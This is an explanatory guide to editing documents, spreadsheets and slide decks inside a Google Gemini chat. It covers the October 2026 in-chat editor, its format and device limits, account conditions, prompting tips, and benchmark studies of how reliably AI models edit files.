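# Editing documents, spreadsheets and presentations inside a Google Gemini chat

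## What Google added on 29 October 2026 and who can use it

The Gemini app is Google's AI assistant, which users chat with at gemini.google.com or in a phone app. Gemini is also the name of the AI models that run the app, so "Gemini 4" means a generation of models, not a version of the app. Google's general help page, *Use Gemini Apps*, lists typical uses such as brainstorming, summarizing complicated topics, and writing first drafts of emails and outlines. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported 750 million monthly users in February 2026, up from 450 million in July 2025, according to PPC Land's *Gemini can now export files directly*.

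Before April 2026, turning a draft from a chat window into a document often meant copying the text, pasting it into a word processor and formatting it there. Google then introduced file generation, which turns a request into a file that the user can download or save to Drive, Google's online storage. *Move from conversation to creation with file generation in Gemini* (Google, 2026) announced the feature on 27 April to customers of Google Workspace (the office suite that includes Docs, Sheets, Slides, Drive and Gmail, along with the business and school accounts that come with it). Two days later, *You can now easily generate files in Gemini* (Sanglaji, 2026), written by a product manager for the app, announced it to everyone else. Its examples were a budget proposal in Excel and a long collaboration condensed into a one-page PDF.

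Both announcements had the same eleven formats:

- Google Docs, Sheets and Slides
- PDF
- Microsoft Word (.docx) and Excel (.xlsx)
- CSV, a bare format for tables
- LaTeX, the typesetting language common in mathematics and the sciences
- plain text (TXT), Rich Text Format (RTF) and Markdown, which is plain text with simple marks for headings and lists

PowerPoint was missing. At launch Gemini made one file per prompt, so a budget and the memo explaining it took two requests.

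The weak point was correcting a finished file. A user who spotted a wrong date could ask Gemini for a new version, or download the file and fix the date in another program. If the user fixed it elsewhere and then asked Gemini to add a paragraph, Gemini would work from the uncorrected copy in the chat unless the user uploaded the file again.

### The two announcements

On 29 October 2026 Google published two posts about an editor inside the Gemini chat. The first appeared on the Keyword, Google's company blog, for the general public. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini gains an in-chat editor for PDFs, Docs and Sheets*, described it as four short paragraphs above a 39-second video, with no author's name, usage figures or limits. According to the post, a file Gemini has made now appears as a preview in the conversation. The user can expand the preview to full screen and type changes, highlight a part to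 ask about it or have Gemini change it, or ask Gemini in the chat to refine the file.

In Google's example, a student uploads handwritten lecture notes and asks for a study guide as a PDF. The student then corrects the guide by hand, has Gemini redo selected text or visuals, and asks further questions about the content.

The second post went up the same day on the Workspace Updates blog, where Google tells administrators of business and school accounts what is changing. According to Rijo, most of the technical detail is there: what happens to each type of file, which accounts have the feature, and how Google is releasing it. The Japanese technology site HelenTech, in *Gemini アプリ、チャット内でドキュメントや PDF、スライドを直接編集可能に* (2026), set out what users can do with three groups of files:

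- **Slides.** Gemini drafts the structure and content, and the user checks the layout, edits directly or asks for a different tone or order.
- **Spreadsheets.** Gemini builds trackers, tables and data models, which the user can preview.
- **Documents and PDFs.** The user edits by hand or by instruction.

### Which files, on which devices

A person's device matters more than their paid plan. Rijo quotes Google's rule that PDFs work on the web and mobile, while all other formats work only on the web. The table combines that rule with HelenTech's list of ways to move a file out of the chat. For the formats in the last two rows, which appear only in the April announcements, the table uses the methods Sanglaji gave for most generated files.

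| File type | Preview and edit on the web | Preview and edit on a phone | Ways out of the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | Yes | Yes | Save to Drive |
| Google Docs | Yes | No | Save to Drive |
| Google Sheets | Yes | No | Open in Google Sheets |
| Slide decks | Yes | No | Open in Google Slides; download as PowerPoint (.pptx) or PDF |
| Markdown | Yes | No | Save to Drive |
| Plain text (TXT) | Yes | No | Save to Drive |
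| Code | Yes | No | None listed |
| LaTeX | Yes, but in HelenTech's list only | No | Save to Drive |
| Word, Excel | Not named | No | Download or save to Drive |
| CSV, RTF | Not named | No | Download or save to Drive |

The last column probably doesn't list every option. Google offered direct download for most formats in April, and there is no sign that it withdrew this in October, so a PDF that HelenTech lists only as going to Drive should also be downloadable. The PowerPoint download is new since April and is useful to anyone whose colleagues don't use Google Slides.

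Phone support does not seem to have expanded since the launch. On the day of the announcement, Schenck (2026) wrote in *Google brings richer document editing to Gemini on mobile and the web* that the phone app could handle only PDFs "at the moment", which suggests that he expected more. None of the Google posts dated between 19 November and 3 December and collected in Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* (2026) announces phone editing for another format. Google could have added formats without announcing them, so the app is worth checking.

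It is also unclear whether the restriction applies to someone who opens gemini.google.com in a phone's browser, because Google contrasts "the web" with "mobile", while Schenck describes a restriction on the phone app. It is safest to assume that editing anything except a PDF needs a computer. Someone who expects to make corrections on a phone can ask for a PDF at the start, or make the corrections later on a computer.

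### What the lists leave open

Gemini has been able to generate Word and Excel files since April, but Google did not name either format as editable in October, nor did it name CSV or RTF. Word and Excel are the most awkward omissions because many offices exchange those files all day. A Word file may open in the preview as a Google Doc does, and Google may have left it out for brevity. Alternatively, the user may have to ask for a Google Doc, edit it, and convert it at the end. This second route is safer to plan for because it relies only on formats that Google has named.

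A smaller uncertainty is how Google classifies LaTeX. HelenTech lists it among the documents that a user can edit by hand or by instruction, but Google doesn't mention it when dividing formats between web and phone. Google may be counting it as code, since a LaTeX file is source text that another program turns into pages. Under either classification, LaTeX editing is available only on the web.

The table makes spreadsheet editing look more certain than it is. Google lists Sheets among the formats that can be previewed and edited, and HelenTech repeats this. But HelenTech's description of each file type mentions direct editing only for documents and slides. For spreadsheets, it describes a preview and a button to open the file in Google Sheets. Users may also be able to type into cells in the chat, as they can type into a paragraph. If a task depends on this, such as fixing formulas by hand,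 it is safer to test it on a small file before building a large one.

Rijo and HelenTech both describe the editor Google announced as one for files that Gemini has generated. In the study guide example, Gemini reads the uploaded notes and writes a new PDF, which the student then edits. So a person with an existing contract or last year's budget may not be able to open it in the chat and change two lines. They can upload it and ask for a revised version, but Gemini will return a newly generated file, in which the layout and passages they didn't ask to change may differ from the original.

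Google's help pages only partly answer this. As of late August 2026, two months before the editor was released, the general help page confirmed that Gemini generates Word, Excel, CSV, RTF and LaTeX files, and that users can save most formats to their device or to Drive. It didn't mention editing files inside the chat. It also listed only Docs and Sheets as Workspace formats, although both April announcements included Slides, so a format's absence from the list is weak evidence that Gemini doesn't support it. The quickest way to check whether Word and Excel files are editable is to generate a one-page file in each format and see whether the preview accepts typing.

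### Accounts, ages and languages

Rijo reports that the editor is open to all users, in every language the Gemini app supports. Google did not limit it to subscribers or particular countries, so in practice anyone who can use the Gemini app with an account can use the editor. HelenTech's author had it working on both a personal and a Workspace account by 30 October, the day after the announcement.

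There are three kinds of account, and Google sets different conditions for each:

- A personal Google account is enough by itself.
- A work account needs a qualifying edition of Workspace, and its holder must be at least 18.
- A school account works only if the institution's administrator has enabled the service.

Users need to sign in, because the editor works on files that Gemini generates, and Google's April note offered file generation to people "signed in to the Gemini app". Some people can use Gemini without an account, but they generally get only text answers and cannot upload files.

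Age limits are stricter for paid plans than for editing. In April, Google opened file generation to users of all ages who have access to the app, according to a copy of the update note on Devicebase, a site that republishes Google's notes. Google's use of "all users" in October suggests the same applies to the editor, though a pupil on a school account still depends on the school for access. As of May 2026, Google required users of a paid AI plan to be 13 or older in most countries, and 18 or older in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, according to its help page for subscribers. A 16-year-old in France can therefore use the editor but can't get the higher limits that come with a plan.

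### What administrators can and cannot do

Google usually releases new Workspace features to organisations on Rapid Release first and to those on Scheduled Release later, which gives administrators time to prepare. The gap can be short, as with a small change to Google Meet in December 2026 that starts rolling out to the second group eight days after the first. The editor had no gap and was already live for both groups by 30 October, according to HelenTech, so an administrator who read the Workspace note the day it came out had no time to warn staff or write guidance.

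Administrators also can't turn off only the editor, as Rijo points out. The same was true of file generation in April, when Google told administrators that the feature had no control of its own and referred them to the setting that turns the whole Gemini app on or off. A school therefore can't let pupils ask Gemini about photosynthesis while blocking them from writing and editing an essay in the same window. It can either allow the app and set rules for its use, or block the app.

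A separate switch for each new feature would also be a burden, and an organisation that already lets staff generate files gives up little by letting them correct those files. The timing is a stronger complaint, since even a week's notice would have let a careful administrator try the editor first.

### Models and limits by plan

The editor is the same on every plan, as far as Google has described it, but the models behind it are not. Google sells two subscriptions that matter here, AI Pro and the more expensive AI Ultra. The roundup of Gemini 4 models that Releasebot reprinted on 3 December gives this division inside the Gemini app:

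| Plan | Gemini 4 models in the app |
|---|---|
| Free | Hydrogen, through automatic selection |
| Google AI Pro | Hydrogen and Neon |
| Google AI Ultra | Hydrogen, Neon and Carbon |

Google describes Carbon as its strongest model for advanced reasoning and long tasks, Hydrogen as its fast model for everyday work, and Neon as a model between the two. Subscribers can pick Neon from a menu. For companies, Google lists all three under Gemini for Business but doesn't break this down by Workspace edition.

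The phrase "through automatic selection" comes from *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026), published by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. Google says in its roundup that Hydrogen is available to "everyone in the Gemini app". That is true, but free users don't choose the model themselves. The app selects Hydrogen or another model based on each prompt.

Hydrogen would be a reasonable model for editing files. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented it as a "daily driver" for agentic workflows, in which a model uses tools to carry out a job over several steps. Google also advertises it for rewriting documents to a prescribed tone and format, building tables, and following instructions over a long exchange, all of which an editor needs. On the intelligence index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, Hydrogen scored 51 at its default high thinking setting, against 50 for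 Argon, a Gemini 4 model that Google aims at harder problems. 凤凰网 cautions that one index doesn't make Hydrogen better at everything. The index also doesn't measure whether a model can edit one paragraph without changing the next.

It is unclear whether Hydrogen edits free users' files. Rijo noted on 2 November that Google had not said which model does the editing on free accounts. It can't have been a public release of Hydrogen at launch, because Google released that model on 12 November, two weeks after the editor. An older Flash model is the most likely candidate (the August help page listed Flash-Lite, Flash and Pro), but that is a guess. Even now that Hydrogen is out, the answer is uncertain because the app chooses a model for each prompt. If it does the same for editing requests, two changes made to the same file ten minutes apart on a free account could come from different models,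 so one good edit would be a poor reason to trust the next.

Google has also not said how much editing a free account gets. Its help page on usage limits describes only the general scheme for the app. Since 17 May 2026, an adult's allowance has been based on computing work instead of the number of prompts. The allowance refreshes every five hours until the user reaches a weekly limit. How fast it runs down depends on the complexity of the prompt, the features the user turns on, and the length of the chat. Premium models use it up faster, and subscribers get a larger allowance.

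When someone revises a long document in a single chat, the fifteenth request probably uses more of their limit than the first. Corrections typed in by hand should not count toward the limit, because they don't use a model, though Google has not confirmed this. Switching devices doesn't help, because use on the web, in the phone app and in the Chrome browser all counts toward the same limits, according to Google's page for work and school accounts. Subscribers who run out can continue chatting with Flash-Lite, the lightest model on the August help page, but any edits made after the switch need closer checking.

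## Making a file and changing it, step by step

A phone can edit only PDFs, so anyone who expects to correct a document, spreadsheet or slide deck should start on a computer. The right format depends on what will happen to the file afterwards. A handout that people will only read can be a PDF, while a report that colleagues will go on changing is better as a Google Doc. From there the procedure is:

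1. Sign in at gemini.google.com and start a new chat.
2. Click "Add files" in the text box and attach any source material.
3. Write a request that names the format, the contents and the layout, then click "Submit".
4. When the preview appears in the conversation, expand it to full screen.
5. Read the whole file before changing anything.
6. Edit by typing, by highlighting a part, or by asking in the chat.
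7. Look through the file again, including the parts that nobody meant to change.

The button names come from Google's help pages from August 2026, before the editor existed, so some may have changed. A temporary chat is a poor place for this work because Google warns that users lose access to it once they leave, so they couldn't return to the conversation to finish editing a file.

### Attaching source material

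Gemini can write a file from a request alone, but many useful files start from something the user already has, such as minutes, sales figures or photographs of a whiteboard. Google's *Upload & analyze files in Gemini Apps* sets these limits:

| Material | Limit |
|---|---|
| Files in one prompt | 10, in any mix of supported types |
| Any file except a video | 100 MB |
| Video | 2 GB per file; 5 minutes in total, or 1 hour with AI Pro or AI Ultra |
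| Audio | 10 minutes in total, or 3 hours with AI Pro or AI Ultra |
| ZIP archive | 10 files and 100 MB, with no video or audio inside |
| Code | One folder or GitHub repository per chat, with up to 5,000 files and 100 MB |

Rijo repeated the ten-file and 100 MB limits in November, so they seem to have remained in place after the editor's release. Google describes the ten-file limit as "subject to availability", which means it may sometimes be lower. Each file in an ordinary folder still counts toward the limit. A student with fourteen photographed pages could combine them into one PDF or send them in two batches.

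Files can also come from Google Drive, but only if the user has connected Google Workspace to Gemini and turned on Keep Activity, the setting that saves their chats.

Three messages can interrupt an upload:

- "You've reached your limit for chats with files" means that the user has uploaded or analyzed too much in a short period. The limit resets after a while, and paid plans have a higher one.
- "Delete data to upload file" means that saved chats and uploads have filled Gemini's own storage, which is separate from Drive. People with personal accounts can delete old activity. On a work or school account, only an administrator can.
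- "Your uploads may be too large for the best results" means that Gemini may miss details or connections in the material.

The last message is the easiest to ignore, because Gemini may still produce a file. A summary of a 900-page inquiry report can look complete while leaving out something important from page 600. It is better to upload the two relevant chapters than the whole report. AI Pro and AI Ultra offer a larger context window (the amount of material a model can take in at once), which Google puts at up to 1,500 pages of text.

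### Writing the request

Google's sample requests are short. One reads "Create a spreadsheet for my students' math progress with weekly scores", and another asks for research on a breed of spaniel "in a doc". Both give a subject and a kind of file and leave the layout to Gemini. A request like this is enough to get a file, and The Decoder's *Google Gemini now generates full documents, spreadsheets, and presentations* notes that the user doesn't have to upload a template. But the user may have to correct Gemini's choices later.

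The user needs to name the exact format. "A doc" could mean a Google Doc or a Word file, and of the two, Google has confirmed in-chat editing only for the Google Doc. If the user doesn't name a format, Gemini may offer to make a file or just answer in the chat.

A fuller request for a set of meeting minutes might read:

> Make a two-page Google Doc from the attached minutes. Start with the decisions, then add a table of actions with the columns Task, Owner and Due date. Use only what is in the minutes, and write "not stated" where an owner or date is missing.

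The last sentence is probably the most useful. Without it, Gemini might fill an empty cell with a plausible name that a reader would have no reason to doubt, whereas "Not stated" shows that the information is missing. The length is also worth giving, as Sanglaji did in April with the example of a single-page PDF.

If the first result is badly wrong, the user can click "Edit text" on the original request, change the wording and click "Update". Gemini then generates the response again. This works well before anyone has corrected the file. After that, a new message in the same chat is safer, because a regenerated response will probably contain a new file without the corrections.

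### Typing a change

A manual edit suits corrections where the user already knows the exact wording, such as a misspelled name, a wrong date or an awkward sentence. The user expands the preview and types, as in a word processor. No model is involved, so the rest of the file should stay the same.

The drawback of typing a correction is that it changes only one place in the file. If a meeting moves from Tuesday to Thursday, the user has to change the day in the heading, the timetable and the closing paragraph. It helps to search the text for the old word before moving on.

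The greater risk is that Gemini will use the old text when it later edits the same file. In Google's study guide example, the student corrects the guide by hand and then asks Gemini for changes. This implies that Gemini works from the corrected version, but Google has not said so explicitly. To test this, you can type a correction and then ask in the chat, "What day does the timetable give for the meeting? Don't change the file." If the answer is still Tuesday, Gemini is using the old text, and the next request should include the correction.

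### Highlighting a part

To edit by selection, the user highlights a passage and tells Gemini what to do with it. This suits a paragraph that is too long, an unclear explanation, or a list that would work better as a table. It also works on visuals, and Rijo points out that Google's phrase "text or visuals" covers a chart or image inside a PDF, which would otherwise be hard to change without the program that made it.

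The user can also highlight something just to ask about it. Rijo describes this as a question about that specific passage, so a reader who doesn't follow one step of a calculation can ask about it without describing where it is. Gemini might treat a question like "Shouldn't this be 1987?" as a request to change the date, but adding "Don't change the file" makes it clear that the user only wants an answer.

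Google describes these edits as applying to "specific sections", which suggests that the text around them stays put, though that is short of a guarantee. Even when it does stay put, the new passage may no longer fit. A shortened paragraph can lose the definition of a term that the next page relies on, or a figure that the conclusion repeats. The request should therefore say what has to survive:

> Cut this paragraph to two sentences. Keep both prices and the name of the supplier. Leave the text before and after it unchanged.

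When editing a visual, it helps to name the single property that should change. In July, Google (2026) gave "Change the aspect ratio to 16:9" as an example for Gemini in Google Docs, which is a different tool, but the same wording should work in a Gemini chat. If the request is "Make this chart clearer", Gemini could change the colours, labels, scale and type of chart all at once.

### Asking in the chat

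To edit by instruction, the user types a request in the chat without highlighting anything, and Gemini revises the file. According to Schenck, the user gets a new preview straight away. This method suits changes to the whole file, such as making the tone more formal, reordering sections, or replacing "client" with "customer" throughout. It is also the easiest way to add something new.

It puts the most at risk, because Gemini decides which passages the request affects. "Make it more professional" could touch every sentence, including those that the user has just corrected. A safer request gives the place, the change and the limits:

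> Add a section called "Costs" after "Timeline", using the figures in the table. Don't change the wording, order or layout of any other section. Then list every change you made.

Telling Gemini to leave the rest of the file alone makes unwanted changes less likely but cannot rule them out. Gemini's list of changes may be incomplete, but the user can start checking there.

Making one change per request keeps mistakes easy to trace, but each request uses some of the user's allowance. A reasonable compromise is to send one request per section, covering all the changes to that section.

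To test how well Gemini keeps to such limits, a user can take a ten-paragraph file they know well, ask for a change to one paragraph, and check that the other nine are unchanged. Asking for the whole file to be rewritten for a schoolchild would show little, because nearly every sentence ought to change.

Factual errors are best corrected first, because Gemini may build on them in later edits. Changes to the whole file come next, then changes to single passages. Small wording changes should come last, so that later edits don't overwrite them.

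### Google's study guide, worked through

Google has used handwritten notes to demonstrate both creating a file and editing it. In April it showed only the first step. 9to5Google's *Gemini app can now generate Google Docs, PDF, Word, and other files* (2026) describes a user who uploads several pages of notes and asks for an "in-depth" study guide. In October Google extended the example to include editing.

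The table follows the October version. The middle column gives Google's description, and the right column fills in the details with an invented biology lecture on enzymes.

| Step | Google's example | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | Photographs of handwritten lecture notes | Six pages, one photo each |
| Request | A study guide as a PDF | "Make a PDF study guide from these notes. Keep the order of the lecture. Copy the table of reaction rates exactly. Put (?) after any word you can't read." |
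| Manual edit | The student changes the guide by hand | Gemini has read 37 °C as 31 °C. The student corrects it in the text and in the table |
| Edit by selection | The student highlights a section and has Gemini change text or visuals | The student highlights the table: "Show this as a line graph, with temperature along the bottom. Use only these values." |
| Question | The student asks further questions | The student highlights "denature": "Explain this more simply. Don't change the file." |
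| Edit by instruction | Not in this example, though Google lists it among the ways to edit | "Add eight practice questions at the end, with answers on a separate page. Leave the rest of the guide as it is." |
| Second look | Not in this example | The student reads the guide again with the notes alongside |

The student corrects the temperature before asking for the graph. Otherwise, Gemini would plot the wrong value, and the student would have to notice the mistake again in the graph, where it is harder to see. The practice questions also come after the correction, since one may well be about the temperature at which the enzyme works fastest.

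The prompt includes a request to mark illegible words because handwriting is harder for a model to read than print. This won't catch every misreading. Gemini would put a question mark after a smudge, but probably not after a 7 it confidently misread as a 1.

Because the guide is a PDF, the student could do all of this on a phone.

### Slides

The changes to slide decks that HelenTech lists, such as a different tone or order, concern the words more than the design.

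It is easier to settle the outline before any slides exist. The user can ask for a list of slide titles as ordinary chat text, rearrange it, and only then ask for the deck:

> Make a deck of eight slides from this outline, for parents who know nothing about the subject. Use one idea and no more than 25 words per slide. Keep my titles exactly as they are.

Naming the audience and tone helps even when they seem obvious. In November 2026 a TechRadar writer tried a one-prompt redesign on his son's art lesson, and the headline calls the result a "corporate monstrosity". TechRadar's *Gemini can redesign entire presentations with one prompt* appears to be about a Google Slides feature, so it doesn't show how the in-chat editor would have handled the lesson. A similar failure is easy to imagine there, though. A request that only asks for a better-looking deck doesn't specify a style, and Gemini is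 likely to default to a business presentation. "Keep it playful, with bright colours and the children's drawings as large as they are now" leaves much less open to interpretation.

Google has not documented several things that presenters often need:

- Speaker notes. A user can ask for them, but should open the deck in Google Slides to see whether they are there. If they are missing, Gemini can write them as chat text for the user to paste in.
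- Moving objects. Google mentions direct editing, but doesn't say whether the user can drag a picture or resize a text box in the preview.
- Company templates. The Decoder's remark that users need no template leaves open whether Gemini would follow one. An organisation with a fixed design should expect to apply it in Google Slides or PowerPoint.
- Animations and transitions, which are also quicker to add in a presentation program.

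### Spreadsheets

Google mentions trackers, tables and data models, but it is unclear whether users can type into cells in the preview. Until that is clear, it is safer to ask Gemini for changes in the chat and make manual corrections in Google Sheets.

A good request gives the column names, the units and one sample row. It should also say which figures the spreadsheet has to calculate:

> Make a Google Sheet for tracking volunteer expenses, with the columns Name, Date, Miles, Rate and Total. Make Total a formula that multiplies Miles by Rate. Add a sum at the bottom that includes any new rows.

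In a preview, a column of typed numbers looks the same as a column of calculated ones, but a typed total won't update when someone changes the mileage. Gemini can probably write formulas, because a data model, which presumably means a sheet that calculates results from a set of inputs, would be of little use without them. In describing the editor, Google hasn't said whether Gemini can do this or whether the preview shows the formula behind a cell. The user can check for a formula by clicking on the cell in Google Sheets.

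The picture accompanying GadgetBond's *Google Gemini can now edit documents, PDFs, and spreadsheets* (2026) shows that Gemini has turned a table into a graph on request. It seems to be a frame from Google's video. GadgetBond describes it as a spreadsheet preview with a request to show the data as a graph instead, and a line graph comparing first-year and second-year figures. Google says the video is about a study guide, so the "spreadsheet" may really be a table inside the PDF. The graph could equally be a picture, so it may not arrive in Google Sheets as a chart that updates with the data.

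Gemini's older way of making charts is better documented. In the web app, a user can upload a spreadsheet, ask for a chart, click "Edit" below the chart, change the type or the labels, and click "Update". Google describes this as a chart in the chat and doesn't say that it becomes part of a spreadsheet. A chart that has to stay linked to its data is simplest to make in Google Sheets after the numbers are right.

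### Going back after a bad edit

Google's descriptions of the editor don't mention an undo button or a version history. The usual keyboard shortcut may undo typing, as in most text boxes on the web, but it would be unwise to rely on it for changes Gemini made. It is also unclear whether a revised file replaces the old preview or appears below it. If it appears below, the earlier version may still be further up the chat.

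Until a user has tested this, it is safest to save a copy before any request that affects the whole file. For a change to a single paragraph, the user can just paste the original into a note and, if needed, paste it back by hand. Asking Gemini to "change it back" is less reliable, because Gemini may write something similar instead of restoring the exact words.

### When a phone user needs something other than a PDF

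File generation was rolling out on all platforms in April, according to The Decoder, and the October restriction applies to previewing and editing. Phone users can therefore still ask for other kinds of file, such as a Google Doc or a spreadsheet, but can't correct them inside the chat.

For a short document, it is easiest to make the file last. The user asks for the text as an ordinary reply, requests changes until the wording is right, and finishes with "Put this text in a Google Doc without changing any words." The file then needs little editing. This works for a letter or an agenda, but less well for a presentation, where the layout matters, or for a sizable spreadsheet.

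Users can change an existing file in two ways. One is to save it to Drive and correct it in the Docs, Sheets or Slides app on the phone. This works well for fixing a wrong name or number, but the user then has to attach the corrected file before asking Gemini for anything more. The other is to describe the change in the chat and ask for a new file, as users did before October. Gemini may then alter parts that were already right, and it is hard to compare two versions on a small screen.

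For plain text, the user can make a PDF first, edit it on the phone and convert it at the end. But Gemini would have to build the second file from the first, so the user gains little and has to check everything twice.

Attaching a corrected file may currently fail on Android. Oberoi (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Some Gemini users say they can't attach PDFs through the Android app*, that files chosen through the app's file picker were failing to attach on phones from several manufacturers. Some users couldn't attach PDFs even though photos and screenshots worked. Sharing the file to Gemini from the phone's file manager appears to work. Clearing the Google app's cache reportedly helps too, but only temporarily.

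## Checking a file that Gemini has edited

Google tells users to double-check Gemini's responses and not to rely on them for professional advice. With an edited file, the user has to check more than the part they asked to change, because Gemini may have altered something else at the same time. There are six kinds of error to look for:

| Error | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Source material misread | 37 °C in the notes becomes 31 °C in the study guide | Only next to the source, because the sentence reads normally |
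| Fact invented | An action in the minutes gains an owner whom nobody named | A name, date or figure that appears nowhere in the source |
| Text changed outside the requested part | The user asks for a shorter introduction, and a price on page 4 changes too | Only next to an earlier copy |
| Number typed where a formula belongs | A total with no sum behind it | The total stays the same when one of the amounts changes |
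| Chart that no longer matches its data | The user corrects a table, but the graph still has the old value | A bar, point or slice disagrees with the table |
| Broken layout | Text runs out of its box or covers a picture | Visible at full size |

Rijo points out that handwritten notes are easy to misread, especially when the writing is joined up, abbreviated or mixed with drawings, and that any mistake carries over into the finished file. One wrong temperature can appear in the text, the table and the graph, so all three can agree and still be wrong.

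Broken layout is the easiest error to notice and often the least harmful. A changed price on a page the user didn't ask Gemini to edit is much worse, because it looks normal and the user has no reason to reread that page.

### What researchers have tested

Several research groups have measured how well AI models edit files, but they tested the models themselves or other tools built on them, not the editor in the Gemini app. It is unclear how much difference that makes. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) found that the same model built much better spreadsheets inside an AI company's own product than inside the researchers' software. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) reports no such advantage for four spreadsheet products, including Claude for Excel and ChatGPT for Excel. The Gemini app could therefore do better or worse than the scores below.

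The Gemini scores are also old, and most come from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google has since replaced. Its successor, Argon, scored 23 points higher on a general intelligence index in September, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Carbon followed in October. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) puts it 293 rating points above Argon for presentation on AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work. The main rivals in these studies, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, also have successors.

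Today's models probably make fewer mistakes than these studies found, though nobody can tell how many fewer from the scores alone. The kinds of mistake they found are likely to be a better guide than the percentages.

### Long chains of document edits

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), a paper from Microsoft Research, comes closest to testing how models revise a document over many requests. It uses 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including recipes, subtitles and accounts. The researchers gave 19 models pairs of edits in which the second should undo the first. In one pair, the model splits an accounting ledger into a file for each type of expense, then merges the files back into one ledger in date order, which should match the original.

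The researchers scored how much of the content survived. Writing 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg cost a model nothing, but changing it to 800 g cost a lot. After ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, every model had lost content:

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
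| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0% | 47.5% | 35.8% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first of the 19 models but still lost about a fifth of the content, while the much lighter Gemini 3 Flash lost nearly two thirds. That gap is a reason to check more carefully on a free account, where the app chooses the model.

Most of the damage came from a few large failures. In 38% of its chains, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost ten or more points in at least one round trip, and drops of that size made up 86% of its total loss. Five good edits in a row are therefore weak evidence that the sixth will be good.

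Weaker models mainly deleted content, while the strongest ones kept it but introduced errors. These errors are harder to spot because they don't leave a visible gap, as a missing paragraph may.

Some of the follow-up experiments used only OpenAI's models, but they suggest which jobs need the most checking:

- Splitting, merging and sorting content into categories was harder than changing individual words.
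- Longer documents suffered more. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 750 words and 59.9% on documents of about 7,500.
- Unrelated files got in the way. GPT-5.4's final score rose from 71.5% to 77.8% when the researchers removed them, so it makes sense to attach only what the edit needs.

These tests were harsher than most editing in a chat because the requests involved reworking a whole document, and in the main experiment the model had to write out every file again. A tool that replaces only a highlighted sentence is less likely to damage the rest. But tools don't always reduce the damage. When Laban and colleagues gave four OpenAI models a basic set of file and coding tools to edit with, the scores fell by about six points on average.

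Images fared far worse in a small additional test, in which Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 63.2% after two edits and 30.0% after 20. Anyone using the in-chat editor to change a visual several times would be safer going back to the original picture for each attempt than continuing to edit the latest version.

### Spreadsheets

*SpreadsheetBench 2* contains 321 tasks based on company reports and filings. They are big jobs: the average workbook has about 12 sheets, and the model has to change nearly 600 cells. The researchers measured the share of those cells that the model got right, and the share of tasks in which every cell in the finished workbook was correct. For charts, an AI judge checked the data and the format against a list. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores were:

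| Task | Required cells right | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in a template | 86% | 29% |
| Build a financial model | 85% | 31% |
| Find and fix errors | 42% | 7% |
| Make a chart | Not measured | 42% |
| All tasks | 71% | 24% |

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, got 35% of the tasks entirely right. The gap between the two columns shows why spot checks are unreliable. A user who checks five cells in a workbook where 86% of the cells are right has almost an even chance of seeing no mistake.

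The most common failures, at least for Claude Opus 4.6, were changing the wrong cells and not inspecting the workbook closely enough. In one banking spreadsheet, Claude used correct textbook formulas but pointed them to the wrong rows, and only 4% of the required cells were correct.

Asking Gemini to find the mistakes is not enough either. When the researchers planted typed numbers among the formulas, Gemini 3.1 Pro repaired only 24% of the affected cells. It repaired only 11% when formulas returned a visible error such as #REF!, although a person can at least see those.

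Yen and colleagues asked more than 18 AI agents to build complete financial workbooks from scratch, and an AI judge scored the workbooks on accuracy, formulas and format. Gemini 3.1 Pro, running on the researchers' own software, ranked behind the leading Claude and GPT models. The best score was 92.4 out of 100 on easy tasks and 72.6 on medium-hard ones.

This study has the clearest evidence that AI tools enter finished values where formulas belong. ChatGPT for Excel, Claude for Excel and ChatGPT Pro tended to do this. The values were usually right, so checking them would not have exposed the problem. On one task, Claude's web app entered the results of a trading simulation as finished values across more than 1,000 rows.

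A real formula can give the right answer and still be wrong. In another case, the formula added up the wrong quarters, but the quarterly figures were so close together that the total matched. The total would have been wrong as soon as someone entered figures that differed more.

A household budget is much simpler than anything in these two benchmarks, so Gemini should get far more of it right. Gemini can still make the same mistakes, but in a small sheet they take only a minute to find.

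### Slides

*PPTArena* (Ofengenden, Man and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,340 edits to 100 PowerPoint decks, from changing text to matching pictures with captions across several slides. AI judges scored the results from 0 to 5. Gemini CLI, Google's tool for using Gemini through typed commands, scored 1.92 for following instructions and 2.15 for visual quality when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge.

On 25 decks, most chosen for difficulty, GPT-5.2 scored the same tool 1.78 and 1.71. The AI tools in the study often failed when one slide depended on another or when a change involved the master slide, which sets the design for the whole deck. The judges' scores agreed fairly well with those of 25 human experts, though more closely on appearance than on instructions.

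Low marks like these don't show whether the model carried out the request badly or damaged the rest of the deck. *EditPPT* (Kim, Jung and Choo, 2026) measured the two separately. It used 183 editing tasks written for 28 real decks, and labelled each object on the affected slides as something that had to change, could change or had to stay the same. It did not test Gemini, but the models it tested are more recent.

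Claude Sonnet 5, working through Anthropic's coding tool, at least partly followed the request on 97.8% of the slides it was supposed to change, but it completed 73.8% of the tasks without a fault. On about 6% of the slides where it found the right object, it also damaged something else. The smaller Haiku 4.5 did so on 15%.

Sonnet 5 also did worse on longer presentations, completing 84% of the tasks on decks of 11 to 30 slides but 56% on longer ones. Missing one slide was enough to fail a task. That rule is strict, but it would probably seem reasonable to a presenter who needs the new company name on every slide.

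Kim and colleagues also built an editor that works out which objects to change, restricts the model to a fixed set of tools and checks the slide afterwards. It left more than 97% of the correctly targeted slides undamaged with every model they tried. This gives some support for highlighting a specific part in the Gemini app, as long as the app confines the edit to the selection.

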